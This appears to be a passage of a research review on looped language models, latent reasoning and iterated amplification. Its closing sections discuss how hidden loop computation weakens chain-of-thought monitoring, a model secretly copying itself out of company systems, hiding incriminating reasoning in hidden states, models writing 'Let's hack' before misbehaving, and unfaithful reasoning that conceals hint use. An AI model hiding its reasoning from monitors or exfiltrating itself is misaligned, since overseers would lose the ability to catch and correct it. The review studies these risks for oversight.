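The internal states of ordinary looped models can also become unstable when the models run for too long. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, traced this to where a layer rescales its numbers. They trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers with four loops, then ran it for more loops. When the layer rescaled only the inputs to its attention and feed-forward parts, each loop added to the state, which grew unchecked, and accuracy eventually collapsed. When the layer rescaled the state itself, the state stayed within bounds but settled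 on poor answers. Adding separate opening and closing layers, like Huginn's, barely changed either outcome. Training with random loop counts helped the design that rescaled only the inputs stay accurate for much longer.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective based on ρ, the factor by which a small disturbance to the state grows in one loop. After t loops, the disturbance has been multiplied by roughly ρᵗ. If ρ is 1.1, it is almost seven times as large after 20 loops, and if ρ is 0.9, it has shrunk to about an eighth. The penalty pushes ρ down, and the researchers combine it with random loop counts. On GSM8K, the smaller Ouro's score fell 20.47% from its peak by eight loops. With the new training, it fell 8.26%, and its peak was 4.01% higher.

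This makes extra loops safer but not necessarily useful, since loops add nothing once the state has settled. Further changes to the state don't always improve the answer either. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) reports slow oscillations that delayed settling near a solution in small networks that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles. Removing an oscillation at that stage left the answer unchanged, but suppressing it earlier made performance worse. These results provide little evidence about when language models stop gaining from loops.

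### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these results compare a looped model with an unlooped one that does less computation, so they don't show whether a developer should spend the extra computation on loops or on something else. A separate scaling study by Schwethelm and colleagues, whose results *SMELT* (2026) summarises, kept the effective depth constant. The looped and unlooped models then did the same amount of computation, but the looped ones had fewer parameters. Across models with 25 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the looped model predicted text as well as an ordinary model with

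N = N₁ + r⁰·⁴⁶ × N₂

parameters, where N₁ counts the parameters in layers that run once, N₂ counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. A repeated block of one billion parameters is therefore worth 1.4 billion with two loops, 1.9 billion with four and 2.6 billion with eight. Four loops cost as much computation as four billion separate parameters, so at equal computation the looped model loses.

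Prairie and colleagues, whose study is also summarised in *SMELT*, instead kept the number of parameters constant and found that the best number of loops rose with the training budget. But each added loop also increased the computation per token and the size of the attention cache, so the result shows that loops are useful but doesn't show that they are the best use of that computation and memory.

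*SMELT*, from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, keeps computation, parameters and cache nearly equal between looped and ordinary models. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 numbers per token and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers cut the width to 1,056, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The looped model ended up with 2.9% more computation and 0.4% more parameters than the ordinary model, and its cache size was within 4%.

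They varied the number of passes through the middle layers in a slightly different version of this model. Lower prediction error is better.

| Passes through the middle layers | Effective depth | Prediction error | Score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.9445 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9257 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9385 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.9360 | 27.3 |

Two passes were best, because each further pass required a narrower model to keep compute equal. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small difference between three and four passes means little. An ordinary model with 18 separate layers, narrowed for the same reason, had an error of 1.9542, worse than with 12 layers, so at this size extra depth helped only when it came from reused layers.

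The researchers then trained 16 pairs of models, the largest with 54 billion parameters, not counting its token tables. From the 12 pairs with the sparsest use of experts, they estimated that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given error by 6.8% to 10% at a budget of 10²⁰ operations and by 14.7% to 18% at 10²¹. The reduction may keep growing with larger budgets, but two of the three estimates for 10²² operations, which is beyond the data, have ranges that extend down to zero. Looping helped most on code, and it helped more on long texts than on short ones.

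Other mixture-of-experts studies that *SMELT* cites mostly agree with it. In one, looped models with 3 and 9 billion parameters beat unlooped models on nearly all of nine benchmarks at equal parameters and computation. Another compared models with 6 and 20 billion parameters at equal training time and also found two loops best. But in a third, which used much smaller models, looped mixtures of experts still had a higher error than unlooped ones.

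So looping can improve a model without extra computation, though the gain is modest and comes from two passes. In *SMELT*, looping doesn't provide its usual memory saving, since the looped model stores as many parameters as the model it is compared with. The comparison doesn't rule out higher loop counts for a developer who can use more computation but has no room for more parameters.

### Adding loops to an existing model

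Iterated amplification would be easier to adapt if a developer could add loops to an already trained model as the decomposition tree grew. The evidence is mixed. The Nanbeige developers found that converting a trained model was clearly worse than training with the loop from the start. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other teams found no benefit from adding loops to ordinary models. McLeish and colleagues (2025) continued training ordinary language models with random loop counts.

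Berghaus and colleagues did get a benefit. They worked with six models of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters that choose among given answers in a single pass, much as a distilled model would. They repeated roughly the middle third of the layers up to four times and retrained the whole model. With K passes, each pass updates the state h by

h ← h + (G(h) − h) / K,

where G stands for the repeated layers. With K = 1 this is the original model, so training starts from something that already works. With K = 4, each pass moves the state only a quarter of the way towards the output of the layers.

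In the main test, models read stories describing the relative positions of objects and had to work out how two of the objects were related. Training stories had at most five statements, and test stories had six to ten. Looping raised the accuracy of Von, a model with 395 million parameters, from 70.6% to 85.7%. A 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 improved from 62.0% to 72.1%, and one with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from 57.7% to 60.2%. Models that can read the text in both directions, such as Von, gained most. Training Von for longer without loops didn't match the looped model's accuracy, and giving each pass its own layers came close only with nearly twice the parameters.

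Von gained nothing when the researchers replaced its update rule with one that uses a learned gate. The original rule also limits what further passes can do. A larger K divides the same path into smaller steps, so additional passes trace the path more accurately without making it longer. As a result, eight passes helped only slightly more than four.

These results show that adding loops can help, but they mainly compare the looped models with single-pass models, not with models that looped from the start. Nanbeige's direct comparison is therefore still better evidence for general language models, and it supports looping from the start. Changing a model that already loops seems easier. Zhu and colleagues made the larger Ouro model by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers after three trillion tokens of training, and they report that the change went smoothly.

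### How many useful steps do the loops add?

The table counts layer applications in one forward pass, at settings where the extra loops still brought some benefit.

| Model | Layers stored | Layer applications | Added by looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest *SMELT* model | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| Von with added loops | 28 | 55 | 27 |
| Huginn, 16 loops | 8 | 68 | 60 |
| Larger Ouro, 4 loops | 48 | 192 | 144 |

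Increasing Huginn's loops from 16 to 32 adds 64 layer applications, but none of its scores on eight general tests rose by as much as two points. Ouro's Thinking version scored higher on the 2024 AIME with three loops (144 layer applications) than with four.

A step of reasoning also takes more than one layer application. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues, a four-layer model with eight loops learned to chain 16 facts, which is two applications per fact. With 27 extra applications, Von could chain 9.6 statements instead of 6.4 before its accuracy fell halfway to the level of guessing, which is about eight applications for each further statement. If these rates held for Ouro, its loops would add between 17 and 72 steps. This is a very loose estimate, because both sets of models were trained directly on simple, repetitive chains.

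If each question in a decomposition tree again takes four layer applications, Ouro's loops raise the number of levels that could fit into one forward pass from 12 to 48 when all the subquestions are independent. When one of the three subquestions at each point has to wait for another, the loops raise the limit only from three levels to five, and Nanbeige's second pass through its layers raises its limit from two to three.

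## Can written reasoning be trained into the loops?

Training can move short chains of written reasoning into a looped model's hidden states with almost no loss of accuracy. The clearest result so far is for school mathematics problems that rarely take more than six steps. Earlier attempts with ordinary models worked for some tasks but failed badly for others.

### Removing the reasoning a few tokens at a time

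Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that wrote out its reasoning, then shortened the reasoning during training. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learned to write 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. In each later stage, the training text left out a little more of the reasoning, starting from the beginning, until the model had to give 408 straight after the question. With the first s of m reasoning tokens removed, training minimises

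−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x),

where x is the question, z the reasoning tokens and y the answer.

This training was fragile. On multiplication, the researchers removed eight reasoning tokens per pass through the training data, and training failed when they removed 16. Even at eight, two runs that differed only in their random starting point had different results, with one solving nine-digit problems and the other failing. Removing tokens from the end of the reasoning also worked much worse than removing them from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, so the model must compute them in the few token positions between those steps and the answer, whereas it can spread work on the first steps over all the tokens of the question.

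The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers.

| Digits in each number | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens in the full solution | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |
| Trained on answers only (%) | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning removed gradually (%) | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Reasoning written out (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On nine-digit problems, the model that no longer wrote its reasoning was 11 times as fast as the one that did. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to predict the hidden states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. It reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit problems.

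Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens because long multiplication needs few sequential steps. The nine partial products don't depend on one another, and adding nine numbers in pairs takes four rounds. Deng and colleagues also tried laying out the reasoning text as a binary tree, which splits the problem into one-digit multiplications and merges the results in pairs. GPT-2 Small learned to do all of this reasoning in a single pass with 95% accuracy on nine-digit problems, but failed on 11-digit ones. Eleven partial products also take four rounds to add, so an extra level in the tree doesn't explain the failure. With the ordinary layout, the model couldn't learn to do 11-digit problems without written reasoning either, but it scored over 70% at four times the usual speed when it still wrote some of the steps.

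Results were weaker on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written reasoning. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, barely improved with gradual removal. Its scores were 28%, 31% and 74%, respectively.

### Distilling several calls into one answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) came closer to iterated amplification in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. Their teacher was a procedure that could call a model several times, and their student was the same model, Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat, trained to answer directly. They ran the procedure on questions without known answers, kept its answer if it was consistent, discarded the intermediate text and trained the student on the questions and the remaining answers.

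One procedure, Branch-Solve-Merge, compares two replies to a user's message. One model call lists criteria, separate calls judge the replies on each criterion, and the program averages the scores. This is a decomposition tree with one split and independent branches. The other procedures either rewrite the question before answering or use a chain of thought.

| Task (accuracy, or agreement with people, in %) | Direct answer before training | Slow procedure | Distilled direct answer |
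|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies, with Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Trivia questions with a biased hint, rewritten first | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Joining the last letters of words, rephrased first | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips, rephrased first | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, with a chain of thought | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The distilled judge produced four tokens per comparison, compared with about 2,100 for Branch-Solve-Merge. It also beat its teacher, partly because the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the replies in both orders, and filtered out any whose winner changed. Practice on a narrow task also helped, even without a slow procedure to learn from. On the last-letter task, a student trained on the model's own filtered direct answers rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. The gains in the table therefore overstate how much of the teacher's multi-step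 work the student absorbed.

The failure on GSM8K was probably due more to the training data than to having too few layers. Yu and colleagues trained on 7,461 questions and answers without any reasoning, and about 43% of the answers were wrong. Deng and colleagues used 378,000 worked problems to train GPT-2 Small, which is about 600 times smaller than the Llama model, and it reached 30% without writing its steps. The original form of iterated amplification also trains only on questions and final answers, so it could fail in the same way even if the student had enough layers.

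### How long a task fits without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) provides a more recent baseline for ordinary models. It measures their time horizons without a chain of thought. A model's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Across 35 open-weight models, doubling this horizon took 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers. On a rough reading of the results, written reasoning doubles the horizon of the best recent models another seven or eight times, making it about 130 to 260 times as long.

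Closing this gap by eight doublings would take about eight times as many layers (1.3⁸) by the layer figure, or about 97,000 times as many parameters (4.2⁸) by the parameter figure. Eight loops would be enough if each counted as a full set of new layers, but loops add no parameters. The two figures may also describe the same growth in model size, because the layer figure comes from comparing different models, and the deeper ones were usually larger as well. If depth grows as the fourth root of the parameter count, as Sheffield and colleagues found, a model with 4.2 times the parameters has about 1.4 times the layers, close to the 1.3 in the layer figure.

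The next table applies both figures to a model that loops all its layers four times. The second row uses the scaling result from Schwethelm and colleagues, in which looping four times is equivalent to having 1.9 times the parameters.

| How the loops count | Size of the gain | Change in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As new layers | 4 times the layers | 39 times as long |
| As the parameters they replace | 1.9 times the parameters | 1.4 times as long |

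The first estimate is almost certainly too high, since most trained models stop improving after a few loops. The second may be too low for reasoning, because the scaling result is based on predicting general text, and loops help more with reasoning than with recall. Neither estimate gives the number of reasoning tokens that loops could replace. Letting a model write two tokens instead of one doesn't enable it to do tasks twice as long.

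### Why latent reasoning had fallen behind

Coconut, an early attempt to replace written reasoning steps, gradually swaps them during training for continuous thoughts that the model feeds back to itself. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut trains only on the final answer, while a later method, CODI, also copies information from a teacher that reasons in text. SIM-CoT adds a training target for every step by training a second model to turn each continuous thought back into the matching written step.

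These methods did well in small models and fell behind in larger ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compiles the GSM8K scores below and adds its own looped model, LOTUS. Coconut's scores come from the SIM-CoT paper.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
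| No reasoning | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | not tested |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |

Fan and colleagues identify two causes. First, Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT produce their latent thoughts one after another, so ten thoughts take ten forward passes. Second, most methods give the thoughts no direct training target. When a model learns to reason in text, every position has a correct next token, but a latent thought trained only through the final answer can end up encoding no useful intermediate result. With Coconut, larger models' thoughts became nearly identical and training collapsed.

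### Supervising every step at once

LOTUS starts from an ordinary Llama model and retrains it to loop. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question once and stores the attention data.
2. The program adds 150 blank tokens after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of the written solution.
3. The whole model runs over all 150 tokens in parallel, six times. Each loop computes hₜ = f(E + hₜ₋₁), where h is the state of the blank tokens, E their learned starting values and f the model.
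4. During training, the model's usual output layer turns each final state into token probabilities. The program compares these with the token at the same place in the written solution.
5. The model writes the answer, using the final states directly. It never has to write out the steps.

Training minimises the error on the answer plus a weighted error on the steps:

L = L(answer) + λ × L(steps)

L(steps) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(Tᵢⱼ | Q)

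Here Q is the question, Tᵢⱼ is token j of written step i, and N is the number of tokens in the written steps. All N terms can be computed together because none of them depends on what the model predicted at another position.

Scoring each position separately could mix tokens from different solutions. Suppose three boxes each hold four red and five blue balls. To find the total, one solution starts with 3 × 4 = 12 and another with 4 + 5 = 9. A model that learned each position on its own might produce 3 × 4 = 9, with every token plausible for its position. Fan and colleagues argue that two things prevent this. The loops compute all the states together, so each state can depend on the ones before it, and training to reduce the answer error favors states that together give the right result.

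### The match at three billion parameters

At three billion parameters, LOTUS averaged 70.0% on GSM8K over three training runs, 1.5 points below written reasoning. Adding CODI's training target raised the average to 70.6%. On three other arithmetic tests, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Most of that lead came from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, LOTUS was a point behind written reasoning.

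LOTUS also spent less time reasoning:

| Time per question (milliseconds) | Written reasoning | LOTUS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, when solutions are short formulas | 339 | 133 | 2.5 times |
| Whole response, when solutions are short formulas | 384 | 181 | 2.1 times |
| Reasoning, when solutions are full sentences | 964 | 141 | 6.9 times |

With full-sentence solutions, accuracy was almost equal, at 68.1% for LOTUS and 68.4% for written reasoning. The speed-up is greater with these longer solutions because a model that reasons in text must write every extra word, while LOTUS always runs six loops.

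This reduces waiting time but not computation. Running 150 blank tokens through the model six times takes 900 token passes. By Deng and colleagues' count, a typical formula solution has about two dozen tokens, so LOTUS does more than 30 times as much arithmetic in the reasoning stage as a model that writes the solution out. Fan and colleagues measured the times on a chip that handled one question at a time and had plenty of spare capacity, and a busy server would have less.

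### Loops, blank tokens and training targets

The researchers also changed parts of the three-billion-parameter model to see which mattered. With the usual loops and blank tokens but no targets for the steps, it scored 63.3% on GSM8K, compared with 38.3% for the model that answered without any reasoning. The loops and blank tokens together therefore added 25 points, and the step targets added about seven more. This is encouraging for iterated amplification because it suggests that a looped student could learn a good deal from final answers alone. But the training set had 385,000 problems, about 50 times as many as Yu and colleagues used.

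Both the loops and the blank tokens were necessary. With only one blank token per step, accuracy was 49.7%, and with five it was 67.5%. The effect of the loops is harder to interpret:

| Loops | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with this many (%) | 14.6 | 23.2 | 52.6 | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| Trained with six, run with this many (%) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

A model trained with six loops and stopped after three did more than twice as well as a model trained with three. Three loops can therefore compute much more than the first row suggests, even though that row seems to show that the problems need five or six. Training with few loops did not produce a good method. A seventh loop brought no gain.

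The design also has a fixed size of six blocks, which is enough for 99% of the GSM8K solutions. For longer solutions, the model has to write out the remaining steps. Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics.

An amplified system could supply the step targets that LOTUS needs, because it writes down every subquestion and reply. But if each question gets its own block of 25 blank tokens, the four-level tree of 40 questions would need 1,000 blank tokens, and the ten-level tree of 29,524 questions would need 738,100. A student trained on the larger tree would have to reuse blocks or learn only the upper levels from targets.

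### Feedback without removing the text

A full-bandwidth transformer keeps writing its reasoning but passes more information from each token to the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the top layer's final state, h, with the vector e for the token just written:

next input = (A × h) ⊙ σ(B × e)

A and B are trained matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the state gets through. The model runs no extra layers, and in a speed test it generated only 2.3% fewer tokens per second.

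Training such a model token by token would be very slow, so the researchers run it over a whole text, shift the resulting states one position to the right, and run it again with these states as feedback. They do this only in the last quarter of training. When trained with at most two passes, the model became unstable if the feedback continued for more passes. When 3% of all training batches had three passes, a model trained on 200 billion tokens stayed stable for 1,000 passes, but one trained on 400 billion tokens did not. Using four passes instead of three in those batches fixed this, and so did using three passes throughout the last quarter.

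The table gives results for one-billion-parameter models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The last column is for a model that processed the question a second time with feedback before answering.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Feedback, 400 billion tokens | Feedback and second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
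| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Because of the extra passes, training the feedback model took about as much compute as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens. A fair baseline would therefore fall between the two ordinary models, and the feedback model does better than that baseline in mathematics.

Feedback often shortened the written reasoning too, mainly before instruction tuning and when the prompt contained no worked examples. In the main tests of the untuned model, the average solution changed little, from 620 to 607 tokens on MATH-500 and from 132 to 138 on HumanEval. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that the shortening was less pronounced after instruction tuning because models without feedback wrote the tuning examples, and the tuned model learned to spell out every step as they did. Training on the model's own solutions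 might keep the reasoning short, but they haven't tested this.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) proposes a wider connection, in which each part of a layer can also use what the same and deeper parts computed for the previous token. But widening the connection does little by itself to make a model stop writing out its reasoning. Deng and colleagues and Fan and colleagues moved far more of the reasoning out of the text because their training methods removed that text.

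### A test with question trees

None of these experiments trains a looped student on a deep tree of questions. Multiplication and school mathematics need few sequential steps, and Branch-Solve-Merge splits its question only once. A direct test would vary the depth of the tree while keeping the number of calculations the same. For example, 63 small calculations can form a binary tree with six levels or a single chain with 63 levels. The prompt would contain all the facts, as in the 2018 amplification tasks, so that differences in stored knowledge wouldn't affect the result.

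The test could compare three students that do about the same computation per answer:

- 12 layers looped four times
- 48 separate layers of the same width
- 12 layers run once, each about twice as wide

All three students would get the same questions and the same number of blank tokens. Each would be trained once on final answers alone and once with the tree's intermediate answers as targets. The researchers would then record the deepest tree each student could solve with, say, 90% accuracy on new questions. To prevent shortcuts in the chain, each calculation should depend on many earlier results, not just the last one.

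If loops supply the missing steps, the looped student should do about as well as the one with 48 separate layers, and both should beat the wide student on deep trees. If the looped student falls well behind the 48-layer one, reusing the same weights hurts its performance. If all three fail at the same depth but improve with intermediate targets, the main problem is the training signal, and more loops won't solve it.

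A second stage would run the full amplification cycle, with each student answering the subquestions for the next round. The researchers could add loops as the tree grew and see whether the student kept up, or whether errors from earlier rounds built up faster than the extra loops could compensate for them.

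## What was written decomposition meant to show, and what would loops hide?

Written subquestions were meant to let an overseer check a hard answer one small step at a time, trace a mistake to the step that caused it, and know that the answer rested on the recorded steps. A looped model can do more of those steps inside a single call, where nobody reads them. Distillation already removes the written steps from the model that users receive, so how much the overseer loses depends on which part of iterated amplification they want to read.

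### Steps small enough to check

Much of the case for written decomposition comes from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to use machine learning for careful reasoning. Its *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. If the copies can delegate too, the group can take on questions that no member could answer alone, although none of them understands the whole problem.

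If people in the tree communicate only in writing, the 15-minute limit also caps how long any chain of thought can go unwritten. The number of layers similarly limits how long a chain of unwritten computation can be in a model's call. Running the layers four times is like extending the time limit to an hour, although the gain from repeating layers is often less than proportional.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways to supervise a system. Supervising outcomes means training it on how well its results score. Supervising the process means checking that each part does its job in a sensible way. Someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements could look for studies, ask whether each was a randomised trial on people like them with a low risk of bias, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. A reader can check each of these steps without knowing whether iron helps.

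This approach suits questions whose outcomes take decades to arrive, and it leaves no final score for a system to game. It also requires developers to limit "the amount of black-box compute, and the amount of uninterpretable intermediate state", but looping adds hidden computation to every call. Ought argues that a model with little hidden computation and memory has less room to build up knowledge that people can't follow.

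Small steps help only if people can judge them. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Other participants then judged single steps without seeing the rest, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

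Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the acceptance thresholds behind this result after seeing the data, and under another setting nine false claims passed. Overly complex steps contributed to eight of those nine errors. In one case, judges accepted that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread, although the subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film had spread.

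### Tracing a mistake to one step

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, used written steps to repair programs that call a language model many times. One program had to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. It first looked for the relevant section of the paper, then took the answer from it. When the answer was wrong, the developers could see whether the program had found the wrong section or taken the wrong answer from the right one, and they fixed that step. They also built a viewer that shows the input and output of every call, even in runs with thousands of calls.

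Accuracy on new papers was 65%, compared with 25% for a simpler program. On two other tasks, the repaired programs scored 70% against 53% and 69% against 38%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of finding errors from the benefit of adding more steps. The developers also had the correct answers, so they knew when to look for a mistake. An overseer in iterated amplification usually doesn't have them and would have to spot a bad step by reading it.

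A model can also make a mistake when it combines correct replies. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ofir Press and others in which models gave the wrong overall answer to about 40% of the questions whose subquestions they had all answered correctly. An overseer reading a written record would see the correct replies followed by the wrong conclusion, but would see only the conclusion if one looped call split the question and combined the replies internally.

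### Answers that depend on the written steps

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting questions into smaller ones makes reasoning more faithful. The study used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections and a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

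In their strictest method, factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first lists two subquestions, one about each band. It answers 1996 to the first and 2004 to the second, in calls that don't include the main question. It can then use these answers to ask more subquestions. Once it has enough information, it is given the main question and all the replies in a final call, and chooses an answer. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with having the model ask and answer subquestions in one continuous text.

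They ran several tests of faithfulness. In one, they cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach its answer. In another, they put a mistake into one step, let the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. The model never mentioned such remarks in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy showed that they had influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

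| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more dependence) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts made the answers depend more on the written steps and less on the user's remark. They also lost about two-thirds of the accuracy that a chain of thought added to the 79.7% the model scored with worked examples but no written reasoning. Some subquestions made no sense without the main question, which probably explains part of this loss. Because the answers depended more on the steps, a mistake in one step was more than three times as likely to change the answer as in a chain of thought.

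The question-and-answer format alone didn't protect the model from the suggestion, which lowered accuracy more when the subquestions were in one text than with an ordinary chain of thought. In another test, where the correct choice in every worked example was "A", the three methods were about equally resistant to the pattern. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which predates models trained to reason at length.

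Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) later found smaller gains from factored decomposition in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They tested three newer open models on 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. They changed one detail at a time, such as a person's use of a wheelchair, and measured how much the answer shifted. They then scored how closely these shifts matched the details the model's explanations credited, with 1 as a perfect match.

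| Model | Ordinary explanation | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 |

All three scores rose, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. On a second measure, which tests whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers to altered questions, the Qwen models improved slightly and Gemma got worse. In Qwen3.5-27B, separate contexts did not reduce the number of details that influenced the answer without appearing in the explanation.

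Luo and colleagues point out that the model has the whole question as input when it generates the subquestions, so a stereotype can influence which ones it generates. Their own method deletes every detail that the explanation didn't cite as a reason and reruns the question. In Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the hidden influences from 12 to 6.

### Transcripts, answers and calls

In iterated amplification, readable reasoning could appear in the transcript that produces a training answer, in the distilled model's own output, or inside each call. Looping affects each of these differently.

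| Where the reasoning could be | What an overseer can read | Effect of looping |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | The question, the subquestions, the replies and the combined answer | The text stays, but more unwritten work can lie behind each reply |
| Distilled model's output | The answer alone, unless developers also train the model to write its reasoning | The text stays the same, with more unwritten work behind it |
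| Inside a call | Nothing in ordinary text | The chain of hidden steps gets longer |

For each question Q, Christiano and colleagues store a transcript of the form

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A),

with k subquestions, their replies and the combined answer A. Only the model that imitates the overseer learns from these transcripts. The fast model sees only Q and A in training, so its output would be just as bare without loops.

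Even the transcript doesn't contain the whole tree. In round ten of the earlier example, it holds three subquestions and their replies, and each reply comes from a model that stands in for thousands of people. To find out how the model reached a reply, the overseer has to split that subquestion too. The scheme therefore never produces a complete written tree that looping could remove.

However, looping can reduce how many questions must be written when a tree is too deep for one call. In the fully sequential version of the ten-level tree, with four layer applications per question, running Ouro's 48 layers once per call would leave 9,841 calls with readable questions and answers. Running them four times per call would leave 1,093. Each call at the bottom of the tree would then cover 40 questions instead of four, and an overseer could read only that call's first question and final answer.

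A developer could instead keep the subquestions small and use the loops to answer each one better. But fewer calls cost less, and Ought expects strong pressure to train whole systems for their overall results. Such training can make the parts lose their separate meanings, so that people can no longer check them one by one.

### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may have to, because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may simply tend to. Their main safety argument concerns tasks where it has to:

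1. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's systems, probably require long planning.
2. A standard transformer can't carry out a long enough chain of steps without writing some of them down.
3. People can usually read what it writes.

If all three points hold, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has a chance to catch the plan. Monitors have already caught models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving, although these models may not have needed to write this down to misbehave.

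Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the argument. A model might write down harmless parts of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. Further training that rewards only results could also make the written reasoning harder to read.

Recurrence weakens the second point, because a looped model can take more steps before it has to write, and a model with latent feedback across tokens may not have to write at all. Researchers call the length of the longest chain of steps a model can take without writing its opaque serial depth. With its usual attention cache, Ouro still has to write something down if a plan takes more than 192 layer applications, but nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan would take.

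In iterated amplification, the shortage of sequential steps that looping is meant to fix also provides some protection. A shallow distilled model can't match a deep decomposition tree, but it also can't form a long plan in a single call. Extra loops relax both limits, and the developer can set the number of loops but can't restrict them to matching the tree rather than forming a plan.

### Chains of thought can be unfaithful anyway

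One reply is that little is lost, because written reasoning is already unreliable. A common test of this gives a model a hint and checks whether the model admits to using it. Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in earlier tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

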